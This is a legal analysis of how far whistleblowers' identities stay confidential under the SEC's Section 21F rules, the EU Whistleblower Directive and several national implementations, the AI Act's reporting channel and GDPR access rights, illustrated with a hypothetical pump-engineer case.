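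Both the statute and the rule also allow disclosures that comply with the Privacy Act, the law under which Yanping Chen sued the FBI. That Act lets an agency release records under a court order or to a congressional committee with jurisdiction over the subject. A judge or committee that wanted a whistleblower's name could try to rely on this exception.

### Sharing with other authorities

The SEC can share a whistleblower's identity without the whistleblower's consent when it decides that doing so is necessary to carry out the Exchange Act and protect investors.

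Most authorities that can receive the information must keep it as confidential as the SEC must. They include the Justice Department, federal and state regulators, the board that oversees auditors, and self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. State attorneys general have the same duty and can receive the information only for a criminal investigation. Foreign regulators and police forces are bound only by whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate. A whistleblower at a multinational company can't easily find out what those assurances are, or whether a foreign court would respect them.

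The Attorney General has more freedom to disclose the evidence than the other recipients do. Section 21F doesn't limit the Attorney General's power to present it to a grand jury, or to share it with "potential witnesses or defendants" during a criminal investigation. Potential defendants haven't yet been charged, so an executive under investigation could learn what the whistleblower said, and perhaps who said it, before any judge had considered whether to allow the disclosure. Prosecutors can use the informer's privilege to prevent this, but the whistleblower can't force them to use it.

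### Filing anonymously through a lawyer

A whistleblower who wants to keep their name from the SEC, so that the agency can't disclose it, must have a lawyer submit the tip. The lawyer leaves section A of Form TCR blank and enters their own details in section B, according to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*.

The whistleblower must still sign a completed form under penalty of perjury and give it to the lawyer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), the lawyer then certifies to the SEC that he or she

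- has verified the client's identity;
- has reviewed the signed form for completeness and accuracy;
- has the client's "non-waivable consent" to give the SEC that form if it asks because it suspects deliberate falsehoods; and
- accepts a legal duty to hand it over within seven calendar days of such a request.

The lawyer keeps the signed original of the form, according to the National Law Review. To ask for it, the SEC needs only "concerns" that the client may have knowingly lied or used a false document. It doesn't need a judge's approval, and the seven-day deadline leaves little time to ask a judge to intervene. The pump manufacturer could raise such concerns by telling the SEC that the engineer's spreadsheet was a forgery. But the form would go only to the SEC, which would still have to keep the engineer's name from the manufacturer.

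The signed form also puts the engineer's name in the lawyer's files. *Baird* and the cases that followed determine whether a court can make the lawyer reveal it.

An anonymous whistleblower who wants an award has to tell the SEC who they are. MoloLamken's *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?* explains that the SEC has to check eligibility because the law bars certain people from receiving awards, including employees of regulators, anyone convicted of a crime related to the case, and some outside auditors. The statute requires identification only before payment, but Rule 21F-10 makes claimants put their names on the application form, so even those whose claims fail have to reveal their identity to the SEC.

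### One tip from submission to trial

Suppose the pump manufacturer is a listed company that told investors in its annual report that the pump had passed every pressure test. The engineer's lawyer sends the SEC the original spreadsheet and an account of who altered it.

The tip itself could identify the engineer. In April 2012, *SEC Whistleblower Reveal Won't Sink Program, Attys Say* (Goldberg, 2012) covered a report that the SEC had inadvertently revealed a whistleblower's identity. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, an SEC lawyer had shown an executive the whistleblower's notebook, and the executive recognised the handwriting. The engineer's lawyer could retype any notes and leave out documents that only the engineer had, but the SEC might then find the tip harder to verify.

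SEC staff can misuse a whistleblower's name once the agency has it. The agency's inspector general reported that a former enforcement lawyer had misused sensitive data on whistleblowers' identities, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC whistleblower IDs misused by staff attorney*. Filing anonymously keeps the engineer's name out of such data until the engineer claims an award.

Next, the SEC will probably ask the manufacturer for its test records. The SEC needn't mention a tip, but if it asks about one test that only three people saw, the manufacturer can narrow its suspects to those three. Requesting records of every pressure test from the past two years would hide the source better.

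If the SEC suspects a crime, it can send the tip to the Justice Department. If the tip includes an altered spreadsheet, prosecutors can then show it to a grand jury or to the manager who altered it. The manager may recognise whose copy it is and so identify the whistleblower.

Most SEC cases settle, so the manufacturer may never get the chance to use discovery. If the manufacturer contests the case in federal court, the SEC will have to name the engineer as a witness or prove the fraud without the engineer's testimony. The company's test data might be enough to prove it. The engineer is more likely to be identified if the manager says that the original spreadsheet is forged, because the SEC may then need someone to testify about where it came from.

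The SEC can also bring some cases before an administrative judge. Under the SEC's Rules of Practice, the manufacturer could then inspect documents from the investigation and ask for earlier statements by the agency's witnesses. SEC lawyers can withhold a document that would identify a confidential source, but not if it contains important evidence in the manufacturer's favour.

### Requests from people the SEC has sued

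Besides the SEC, defendants can go to a whistleblower's lawyer for the whistleblower's information, as happened in an SEC lawsuit over an alleged $73 million fraud. The defendants included the investment fund manager Princeton Alternative Funding and the credit reporting company Microbilt. The defence wanted a retired lawyer's communications with two people who had tipped off the SEC about the alleged fraud. *SEC Defendants Fight Ex-Latham Atty For Whistleblower Docs* (Corso, 2024) reported Microbilt's argument that the lawyer's work for the two whistleblowers wasn't privileged.

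In October 2024, a federal judge in New Jersey ordered a former Latham attorney to hand over SEC whistleblower communications after one of the whistleblowers dropped his objections, as Corso (2024) reported in *Ex-Latham Atty Must Turn Over SEC Whistleblower Docs*. Section 21F lets two people report jointly, but each then has to consider what happens if the other stops resisting a subpoena.

The defendants had less success getting information from the SEC than getting what the whistleblowers had told their own lawyer. They asked to question four SEC lawyers under oath and to see redacted notes of witness interviews, saying that they wanted only facts. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge J. Brendan Day refused because the notes were work product, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Attorneys Escape Request to Disclose Notes in Microbilt Suit* (2025).

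A whistleblower can also be the defendant in an SEC case. *SEC Must Provide Names To Compliance Chief In Fraud Suit* (Perera, 2025) describes a chief compliance officer whom the SEC accused of playing a role in a fraudulent stock offering. In December 2025, a federal judge in Illinois ordered the SEC to give him the names of agency staff who knew about his whistleblower claims. The order didn't threaten his confidentiality, since he already knew what he had reported and wanted to use it in his defence.

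### Awards and the failure of redaction

When the SEC announces an award, it normally withholds the names of the whistleblower and the company. In April 2026 it awarded more than $50 million in an order that named neither, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). But the order disclosed that the company had misled investors about the success of one of its units, and that executives had also settled. Someone who follows the SEC's cases closely might be able to guess the company from those details.

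The public list of cases eligible for awards reveals less, because the SEC posts a notice whenever the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Claim an Award* page says that a notice doesn't mean a tip led to the case, so the pump manufacturer couldn't tell from the list whether anyone inside the company had talked.

In June 2020, the SEC awarded about $50 million to one claimant, then its largest award to an individual, and rejected a second claimant. The published order concealed both names, the company and the case number, but the redaction failed when the rejected claimant appealed to the Seventh Circuit without a lawyer, using their real name.

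In August, the SEC asked the court to uphold its decision, and its motion named both the rejected claimant and the bank it had penalised. Anyone who read the motion could connect that bank to the $50 million award. BrokeAndBroker's *Identities of SEC Whistleblower and Respondent Bank Outed* (2020), a post on a securities-law blog, quotes the motion and an SEC order from that November, in which the SEC said the rejected claimant had waived confidentiality by appealing under their own name.

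The SEC was probably right that the rejected claimant had waived confidentiality, but the successful claimant had not. The SEC redacted the court records to hide the successful claimant's identity, but the bank could now learn that someone had been awarded about $50 million for reporting it. The blog post raises the question of whether the SEC should have tried to have parts of the file sealed. A whistleblower who does everything right can still lose some protection because of another claimant's decision.

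Other claimants have appealed as "John Doe". A *Petition for Review* (2023) to the D.C. Circuit conceals the claimant's name but gives the title of the SEC's case, which reveals who the SEC had sued. *DC Circ. Orders SEC Rethink Of Whistleblower Claim* (Corso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the same court told the SEC to explain better why it had denied an award to an anonymous claimant. Claimants can therefore contest a decision without revealing their names, but they need to ask for secrecy at the start.

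### What an employer can still ask

Section 21F(h)(2) restricts the SEC and the authorities it shares information with. It doesn't stop an employer from trying to work out who went to the SEC, or from asking about it in a lawsuit.

The most useful ruling on this is *BofI Federal Bank v. Erhart* (2016), from the US District Court for the Southern District of California. Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, reported the bank to the SEC and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. He sued BofI for retaliation, and BofI sued him for allegedly taking and spreading confidential information. BofI then subpoenaed his lawyer, Carol Gillam, for all her communications about the bank since September 2013. Gillam withheld what she had sent to the regulators, and BofI asked the court to hold her in contempt.

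Judge Nita Stormes ruled that Gillam couldn't use the law-enforcement privilege, both because she wasn't a government body and because she had raised it too late. The judge also ruled that Gillam couldn't rely on Section 21F, because it protects against disclosure "by the SEC, and not by individuals". Erhart had also revealed himself as a whistleblower when he filed his own lawsuit.

But the judge held that Gillam's communications with the regulators were work product. Sending them to the agencies hadn't waived the protection, because Gillam and the agencies shared an interest in uncovering wrongdoing at the bank. The agencies' confidentiality rules also suggested that they wouldn't make her work public, so the SEC's rule did help her indirectly.

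BofI could have overcome the work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the documents. But it had undermined that argument by telling the court in another motion that whether Erhart had also reported to regulators was irrelevant. Erhart had also agreed to list everything he had taken and everyone who had received it. The judge denied the contempt motion but said the bank could try again for particular documents if they became more important.

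An anonymous whistleblower can't rely too heavily on work-product protection, because it doesn't cover the underlying facts. An employer could still ask an employee in a deposition whether they had contacted the SEC. To avoid answering, the employee would need another objection, such as relevance or the government's informer privilege.

Erhart sought documents that BofI said OCC confidentiality regulations prevented it from producing. In its *Order on Joint Motion for Determination of Discovery Dispute No. 6* (2018), the same court later held that the regulations couldn't override the ordinary discovery rules, because the statute behind them gave the OCC no power to create a privilege. Several other federal courts have disagreed. The SEC's rule has a stronger basis because Congress wrote the prohibition into section 21F itself, but the prohibition applies to the SEC and not to employers.

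Section 21F forbids employers to retaliate and entitles whistleblowers who win to reinstatement and double back pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Soon afterwards, a federal judge in New Jersey rejected a claim by an employee who had testified to FINRA but couldn't show that he had reported to the SEC, according to the National Law Review's *Retaliation Plaintiff Not a Covered Whistleblower under Plain Reading of Dodd-Frank Act*. Someone who tipped off the SEC anonymously therefore has to prove that they were the source to win a retaliation claim under section 21F.

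Rule 21F-17, which does bind employers, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". In 2015, the SEC fined KBR, the contractor in Harry Barko's case, $130,000 under the rule. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign statements that threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC didn't know of anyone whom the statements had stopped from reporting.

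The rule also covers people who aren't employees. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* describes a company whose investors sued to get their money back, then settled on terms that forbade them to contact the SEC on their own initiative. When the company learned that the investors had answered an SEC subpoena, it sued them for breaking the agreement. In November 2021, a federal judge in Manhattan held that the company had broken the rule and rejected its argument that the rule protected only employees, according to Troutman Pepper's *SDNY Backs SEC Whistleblower Protections, Clarifying Their Scope* (2021).

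Rule 21F-17 protects a person's freedom to talk to the SEC much better than it protects the secrecy of the conversation. It doesn't expressly forbid an employer to ask who contacted the SEC. If the pump manufacturer questioned all three engineers and threatened to dismiss whoever had done so, the SEC could argue that this would impede future reports. That argument would be harder to make about one relevant question in a genuine lawsuit.

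### Tips about AI companies

Section 21F covers violations of securities law, so an engineer who thinks an AI model is dangerous needs to connect the danger to investors. If a developer told investors that its safeguards blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, and its managers knew this was false, the statement might be securities fraud. This can apply to private companies too, since they also sell shares to investors. But if the company had said nothing misleading, a report about the same weak safeguards might not qualify, and the engineer couldn't count on section 21F to keep their name confidential.

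Employees can also complain about contracts that discourage them from reporting. In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler about the company's nondisclosure agreements, as Nicodemus (2024) reported for Compliance Week. They alleged that the agreements prohibited and discouraged them from reporting securities violations to regulators, and made them waive their rights to whistleblower awards. They also said staff had to notify OpenAI about communications with government regulators.

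This complaint suited the SEC because an agreement that impedes reports to the agency can violate Rule 21F-17 by itself, whether or not OpenAI's models were unsafe. The alleged notification requirement is the worst of the three for anonymity, because an employee who obeyed it would reveal themselves to the company however carefully the SEC protected their name.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires companies listed on a US stock exchange to give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. The audit committee, a group of directors that oversees the accounts, must provide it. This duty now applies to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

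An employee could use the Sarbanes-Oxley complaint channel to report that Anthropic had recorded revenue it hadn't earned. A warning that a model had deceived its testers normally wouldn't be an accounting complaint, although a company can accept both through the same hotline. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the company to let employees report anonymously, but it doesn't make their reports privileged, so a litigant could seek them like any other hotline reports.

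The SEC encourages employees to report internally, and its *Danon vs Vanguard* (2016) brief calls such reports important for detecting and stopping unlawful conduct. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days can keep the date of the internal report when claiming an award. But the company will already have that report, and if the SEC starts asking about the same facts, the company can look for the author among the few people who could have written it.

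## The EU Whistleblower Directive's confidentiality rule and its exceptions

Section 21F binds the SEC but leaves employers free to look for the whistleblower. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), puts a duty of confidentiality on employers too, and on the companies that run their hotlines.

An EU directive requires member states to pass laws that achieve a particular result. Countries had until 17 December 2021 to pass theirs, and two more years to require internal reporting channels at companies with 50 to 249 workers. A whistleblower at a private company generally has to rely on the national law rather than the Directive itself, though judges interpret that law in line with the Directive where they can.

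The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. The breach must fall within listed areas of EU law, such as financial services, product safety and environmental protection, although member states can extend protection to other areas. If the pump manufacturer had a European subsidiary, a falsified pressure test there would probably count as a product-safety breach.

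### Who has to keep the name secret

Under Article 16(1), only "authorised staff members competent to receive or follow up on reports" may learn who the whistleblower is, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The rule also covers any other information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the whistleblower's identity. An employer can't avoid the rule by putting a general consent clause in employment contracts, because under Article 24 employees cannot waive their rights under the Directive.

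The ban on indirect identification is hard to reconcile with investigating the report. If an investigator shows the manager the engineer's copy of the spreadsheet and the manager works out whose it is, the investigator has, on a strict reading, disclosed the engineer's identity. Asking for the records of many tests, as the SEC might, would be safer. The Directive addresses a similar problem with acknowledgements. A regulator must normally confirm receipt of a report within seven days, but it can skip this if it reasonably believes that confirming would put the whistleblower's identity at risk.

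The authorised staff may also be more senior than the whistleblower expects. The Directive's preamble suggests that a smaller company could give the role to its head of human resources, its chief financial officer or a board member, provided that the person has no conflict of interest. An employee's confidential report may therefore go to someone who can influence their promotion.

Article 8(5) lets an outside company run the reporting channel and applies the same confidentiality safeguards to that company. The preamble adds that outside lawyers, auditors and trade union representatives could do this work. A European hotline vendor therefore has a confidentiality duty under national law as well as any contractual duty. But the vendor can still give the name to the employer's authorised staff, so an engineer who wants to keep their name from everyone at the company still needs to report anonymously.

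Article 16's duty of confidentiality doesn't apply to journalists, because it covers only reports made inside an organisation or to a public authority. The protection of journalists' sources depends on each country's press law. According to the preamble, whistleblowers who intentionally reveal their identity when they go public lose the protection of confidentiality.

Employers and authorities must also keep a record of every report they receive. If they transcribe a phone call, they must offer the caller the chance to correct the transcript and sign it. This helps prevent an employer from misrepresenting what the whistleblower said, but it produces a signed document that a court could later demand. Employers and authorities can keep the record only as long as necessary and proportionate, and the Directive sets no fixed limit.

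The last paragraph of Article 16 protects the employer instead. An authority that receives a report containing trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

### Four questions for a court

Article 16(2) allows disclosure without consent only if EU or national law requires it and the obligation is "necessary and proportionate". The obligation must arise in an investigation by a national authority or in judicial proceedings. It can serve, for example, to protect the rights of the "person concerned", the Directive's term for the person or company that a report accuses of a breach or associates with one.

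A court that receives a demand for the name therefore has to decide

1. whether any law requires disclosure;
2. whether the demand arises in the right kind of proceeding;
3. whether the proceeding needs the name; and
4. whether disclosure would be proportionate.

An employer fails at the first step if it would merely find disclosure useful or has only promised somebody the information in a contract. A foreign order probably fails too, since "national law" almost certainly means the law of an EU country. Suppose the injured worker sues the pump manufacturer in Texas and asks for hotline reports that its German subsidiary holds. The request creates no obligation under German or EU law, but an American judge might still order the company to produce the reports. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't take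 away an American court's power to order it, although the judge should consider the foreign country's interests. The company could then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Article 16(2) doesn't cover a company's own investigations and disciplinary hearings, because the company is neither a national authority nor a court. A manager who faces dismissal over the pressure test can't use it to get the engineer's name from human resources. The manager may have a better chance after suing over the dismissal.

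Whether disclosure is necessary depends on what the name would add to the evidence. As with the informer's privilege, the engineer's name would add little if investigators could prove the alteration from the company's own test data. Before ordering disclosure, a judge could also ask whether a redacted report would be enough.

Proportionality can rule out disclosure even when the name would be useful. A manager who could go to prison has a much stronger claim to learn it than one who faces a written warning, and the engineer has more to lose if the manager still runs the team. A judge could also limit who learns the name, where national procedure allows.

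Article 16's default is much better for whistleblowers than the American one. It keeps the name secret unless whoever wants it can fit within the exception, whereas Rule 26 requires the person who wants secrecy to show good cause for a protective order.

The wording leaves unclear whether judges must weigh each case, because "necessary and proportionate" describes the legal obligation, not the particular disclosure. A government could therefore argue that a general disclosure law meets the test if it is reasonable overall. I think this reading is less likely to succeed, because EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly and the preamble calls confidentiality "essential" for preventing retaliation.

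The exception also protects the accused. Article 22 guarantees persons concerned a fair trial, the right to be heard and the right to see their file. Countries may protect whistleblowers more than the Directive requires, but not at the expense of these rights, so a national law that always kept a whistleblower's name secret could conflict with the Directive.

### Criminal cases

Article 3(3) provides that the Directive does not affect several bodies of law, including the rules on classified information, legal and medical privilege, and criminal procedure. The exemption for privilege helps an engineer who has confided in a personal lawyer, but the one for criminal procedure could make it easier for prosecutors and defendants to learn a whistleblower's name.

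The Directive's preamble suggests that Article 16 applies to at least some criminal cases. Its example of a law that could require disclosure under Article 16(2) is Directive 2012/13, which gives suspects the right to information in criminal proceedings, and that example would make little sense if Article 16 never applied to such cases. The opposite reading would put criminal cases outside Article 16 altogether, so a prosecutor who can demand the whistleblower's name under national criminal procedure would not have to meet the Directive's tests of necessity and proportionality.

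Which reading is correct may matter less at trial, because Directive 2012/13 has its own balancing test. The directive gives the defence access to the evidence, but authorities can withhold particular material if disclosing it could seriously threaten another person's life or fundamental rights, provided the trial remains fair.

Human rights law also limits how far prosecutors can rely on an unnamed witness. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), Dutch courts had convicted a man of armed robbery mainly on the statements of two anonymous people. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. It accepted that police could use anonymous informants during an investigation, but said that treating their statements as sufficient evidence for a conviction was "a different matter". Later rulings have been more flexible where the defence had other strong safeguards. The US Supreme Court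 made a similar distinction in *Roviaro* and *McCray*.

### Warning the whistleblower first

Article 16(3) requires that whistleblowers be told before anyone discloses their identity under the exception. A public authority must also explain its reasons in writing. The notice requirement is an advantage over Rule 45, under which a whistleblower may never hear about a subpoena.

The Directive expressly requires written reasons only from the "competent authority", which it defines as a national authority. An employer or hotline vendor that has to comply with a court order must still make sure the whistleblower gets notice, but the Directive doesn't clearly require it to give written reasons.

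Notice isn't required if it would jeopardise the investigation or court case. Prosecutors could often argue this when the whistleblower is a suspect or might warn one. Notice seems less likely to endanger an ordinary lawsuit over a dismissal, in which both sides already know about the report.

Article 16(3) sets no minimum notice period and gives the whistleblower no right to suspend the disclosure while a judge considers an objection. Both depend on national procedure. A letter that arrives the afternoon before the employer hands over the file may satisfy the Directive's wording, but it leaves very little time to find a lawyer.

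### Anonymous reports

Article 6 lets each country decide whether employers and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Under German law, for example, internal channels should process anonymous reports, but employers don't have to provide a way to submit them.

Anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified and suffer retaliation get the same protection as other whistleblowers. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the Directive requires the employer to prove that it had good reasons for its actions. But whistleblowers must admit to making the report to use this rule.

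The Directive is less clear on whether an employer may trace an anonymous whistleblower. Article 16 bans disclosure, and a company that compares writing styles or searches its server logs hasn't necessarily disclosed anything. If unauthorised staff do the search, the company has probably failed in its separate duty to keep the whistleblower's identity from them. A search by authorised staff is harder to challenge, though a court might treat it as an attempt to hinder reporting, which member states must also penalise.

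### A disciplinary case in four countries

Suppose the engineer reports through the company's internal channel that the manager altered the pressure test. The company wants to dismiss the manager, partly because of the report, and the manager demands to know who made it. Whether the manager is entitled to know varies considerably between countries.

Italy has the most specific rule. Under article 12 of Legislative Decree 24/2023, an employer can't reveal a whistleblower's identity in a disciplinary case if the charge rests on findings separate from the report, even if the report led to them. If the charge rests wholly or partly on the report, and the accused employee can't mount a defence without knowing who made it, the employer may use the report only if the whistleblower expressly consents to being identified. The whistleblower can therefore block its use by refusing consent, which American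 whistleblowers usually can't do.

Under the Italian rule, a manager who falsified a safety test might keep their job because the only witness, an engineer, is afraid. But the rule also gives the company a good reason to investigate properly, because it can discipline the manager without the engineer's consent if it recovers the original test data from its server.

In Germany, section 9 of the Whistleblower Protection Act (HinSchG) lists who may receive the name without consent. The reporting office may give it to

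- criminal investigators who ask for it;
- an authority that orders disclosure in administrative proceedings after the report; and
- a body entitled to it under a court decision.

Special rules also apply to transfers within the financial and competition regulators. Neither the accused manager nor the manager's boss is on the list. Any other disclosure must be necessary to follow up the report, and the engineer must consent separately each time. If the manager challenges the dismissal in a labour court, the company has to prove its grounds, which may be difficult without calling the engineer as a witness.

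Section 9 also removes identity protection from anyone who reports false information deliberately or through gross negligence. This goes further than the Directive's preamble, which excludes people who "deliberately and knowingly" report false information and protects those who make honest mistakes. A defender of the German rule could answer that a grossly careless whistleblower lacks the "reasonable grounds" that Article 6 requires for believing the report is true.

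In practice, the company may have to decide whether the report was false before any judge does. The manager will probably say that the engineer forged the spreadsheet or misread it. If the company believes the manager and reveals the engineer's name, a later ruling that the report was accurate can't make the name secret again.

French law is stricter as written. Article 9 of the Sapin II law, which France amended in 2022 to implement the Directive, forbids disclosure of anything that could identify the whistleblower without their consent, so the company has no general right to name the engineer to the manager. The company may disclose this information without consent only to the judicial authorities, and only when the people handling the report have a legal duty to tell them about the facts. The whistleblower must then receive notice and a written explanation, unless this could compromise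 the case.

A French employer may still be able to use what an unnamed witness told it. In March 2025, France's highest court for civil cases, the Court of Cassation, considered a dismissal based on statements from colleagues who feared reprisals and whose names the employer had withheld. It held that a judge can rely on such statements if other evidence supports them. Without it, the judge must ask whether the employer needs the statements to prove its case, and whether the harm to the dismissed employee's right to a fair hearing is strictly proportionate. The ruling gives labour courts a way to hear the engineer's evidence without naming the engineer, although it wasn't about Article 16.

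Ireland's exceptions are the broadest of the four. Section 16 of the Protected Disclosures Act repeats the Directive's exception almost word for word, then adds others. A recipient may disclose the name if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent a serious risk to state security, public health, public safety or the environment. They may also disclose it where the law otherwise requires it. Neither addition expressly includes the Directive's full test, and the first doesn't depend on a legal obligation, so an Irish whistleblower could argue that both are too wide.

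Irish disciplinary practice also tends to favour the accused. Under a code of practice from 2000, fairness may require an employer to reveal the source of an allegation or let the employee question witnesses. The code isn't binding law, but tribunals take it into account. An Irish employer therefore risks either running a disciplinary process that a tribunal may consider unfair or making a disclosure that may be a crime. It can avoid both problems by getting the engineer's consent or proving the case from other evidence.

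### Penalties for revealing the name

Article 23 requires countries to have "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for anyone who breaches the duty of confidentiality. These penalties vary widely. In France, disclosure can lead to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. Italy's anti-corruption authority can impose fines of €10,000 to €50,000. German law allows fines of up to €50,000 for an individual who reveals the whistleblower's identity deliberately or recklessly, and less for ordinary negligence. In Ireland, a breach is a criminal offence that can lead to prison.

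A €50,000 fine is unlikely to deter a large company that stands to lose a major contract, but a human resources officer whom a manager is pressing for the whistleblower's name may well worry about a criminal record. Penalties for individuals are therefore more useful than the size of the fines suggests. However, they do not prevent lawful disclosure, because an officer who obeys a valid court order is not penalised.

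Article 23 also requires penalties for whistleblowers who knowingly report false information. An accused manager can use that provision to argue for disclosure, since a court can't punish a false accuser without knowing who it is.

### What the Commission's evaluation has found

Courts have given little guidance on these exceptions so far. The EU Court of Justice has fined several countries for putting the Directive into national law late, but it doesn't seem to have ruled on what makes disclosure necessary and proportionate under Article 16(2). Judges in different countries could therefore interpret nearly identical wording quite differently.

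The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is evaluating the Directive. According to Nowers and Terracol (2026) in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, the process began with a consultation that opened in August 2025. The Commission then ran a public questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April 2026. The Directive required the final report by 17 December 2025, but the evaluation was still under way in June 2026, according to a technical annex by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC (2026)), an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and civil society groups. The Commission therefore had no final findings on confidentiality by then.

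The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, based on a survey and visits to five countries, found that national laws had generally brought clearer rules and stronger reporting channels, but that major gaps remained in practice. Many of the people consulted also thought the Directive covered too few subjects. Its limited scope affects confidentiality because employees who are unsure whether a complaint concerns a listed area of EU law can't know whether Article 16 protects their names.

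The headline findings of an earlier Commission report on how countries had implemented the Directive also included little criticism of their confidentiality rules. According to JD Supra, the report called for improvements to the laws' scope, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation. This is only weak evidence that confidentiality works, because the report examined whether national laws matched the Directive, and employers can ignore a law even if it fully matches Article 16.

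### Reports about breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date.

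Some AI whistleblowers already had protection before August 2026. Pingen (2026) notes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that a report could qualify if it also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product-safety law and so was already covered. That argument now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026.

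The amendments postponed many of the duties that an employee might report a company for breaking. Most requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products on 2 August 2028. An employee who reports in 2026 that a hiring tool doesn't meet these requirements may not yet be reporting a breach. The Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", but this could be hard to show more than a year in advance. Employees of companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are in a clearer position because the rules for those models have applied since August 2025.

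### The AI Office's own reporting tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. Whistleblowers can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page promises "a high standard of confidentiality" and internal procedures to protect identities, but doesn't explain when the Office might have to disclose a whistleblower's identity.

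Article 16 sets out what member states must require, so it doesn't bind the AI Office directly. The "competent authorities" in the Directive are national ones. Under Article 6(4), people who report to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, but this protection is easier to apply to an employer's retaliation than to the EU body's own handling of the whistleblower's name.

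The AI Office has partly filled this gap by voluntarily committing, according to AIWI, to the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. Only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the drafting of the policy, so it isn't a fully independent judge, and it acknowledged that it couldn't verify how the protections work in practice.

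The Office also has binding duties under Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how EU institutions handle personal data. The European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page cites this regulation as the legal framework for a similar channel about large digital platforms. The EU treaties also impose a duty of professional secrecy on the Commission's staff.

The Court of Justice applied that duty in a whistleblower's case, *Adams v. Commission* (1985). Stanley Adams, who worked for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's anticompetitive practices and asked it to keep his name secret. During its investigation, the Commission gave Roche copies of some of the documents, which the company used to identify him. The Swiss authorities arrested Adams, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody.

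The Court held that an institution that accepts information on condition of anonymity must respect that condition. It found the Commission liable because the Commission had learned that Roche was considering a criminal complaint against the informant and hadn't made a reasonable effort to warn him. But the Court halved his compensation, partly because he hadn't told the Commission that the documents could identify him. An employee who sends internal files to the AI Office should therefore explain which ones could identify the employee.

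The same danger exists today because an AI company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it. New procedural rules for these cases took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. In the preamble, the European Commission recognises both the company's right to see its file and the need to respect legitimate interests in confidentiality. To balance the two, the draft rules would have let the company see the documents cited in the Commission's preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted, and possibly get wider access on terms set by the Commission, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

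A whistleblower's name should be easy to redact under such rules, but the content of a document is harder to redact. To defend itself, the company may need to see a memo about a failed safety test, but if only four researchers received it, seeing it could narrow the suspects to those four. The AI Office could avoid this by using the tip to decide what to request, then demanding the memo from the company and citing the company's own copy.

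A national court could also ask the Commission for a whistleblower's name. The Commission's archives are inviolable under EU law, so a national judge can't simply have them searched. But in *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing industry wanted the Commission's inspection reports, and the Court of Justice held that the Commission had to cooperate unless it had imperative reasons to refuse. The Commission could argue that protecting its informants is such a reason, and the Court of Justice would decide whether it is.

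An employee also needs to choose the right form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes two other channels, one for general complaints and one for businesses that build on another company's model. Both require the complainant's name. According to the business channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and the company under investigation can get access to the file to defend itself.

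## Data access requests by the accused person

An accused manager in the EU can look for the whistleblower's name before any lawsuit or disciplinary hearing by asking the company for the personal data it holds about the manager. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives this right to anyone whose data an organisation holds. The manager can make the request by email and doesn't have to give a reason, and the first copy is free.

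Under Article 15, the organisation must say whether it holds data about the person, provide a copy and explain, among other things, why it uses the data and who has received them. If the data came from someone else, the person is also entitled to "any available information as to their source". If an engineer reports that a manager altered a pressure test, the report is data about the manager and the engineer is its source.

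Article 14 requires the organisation to provide this kind of information without being asked, usually within a month of getting the data. But an employer can wait if telling the manager would seriously impair an investigation. Only individuals have these rights, so the pump manufacturer couldn't use them to find out who had reported it to a regulator.

### Exceptions for other people's rights

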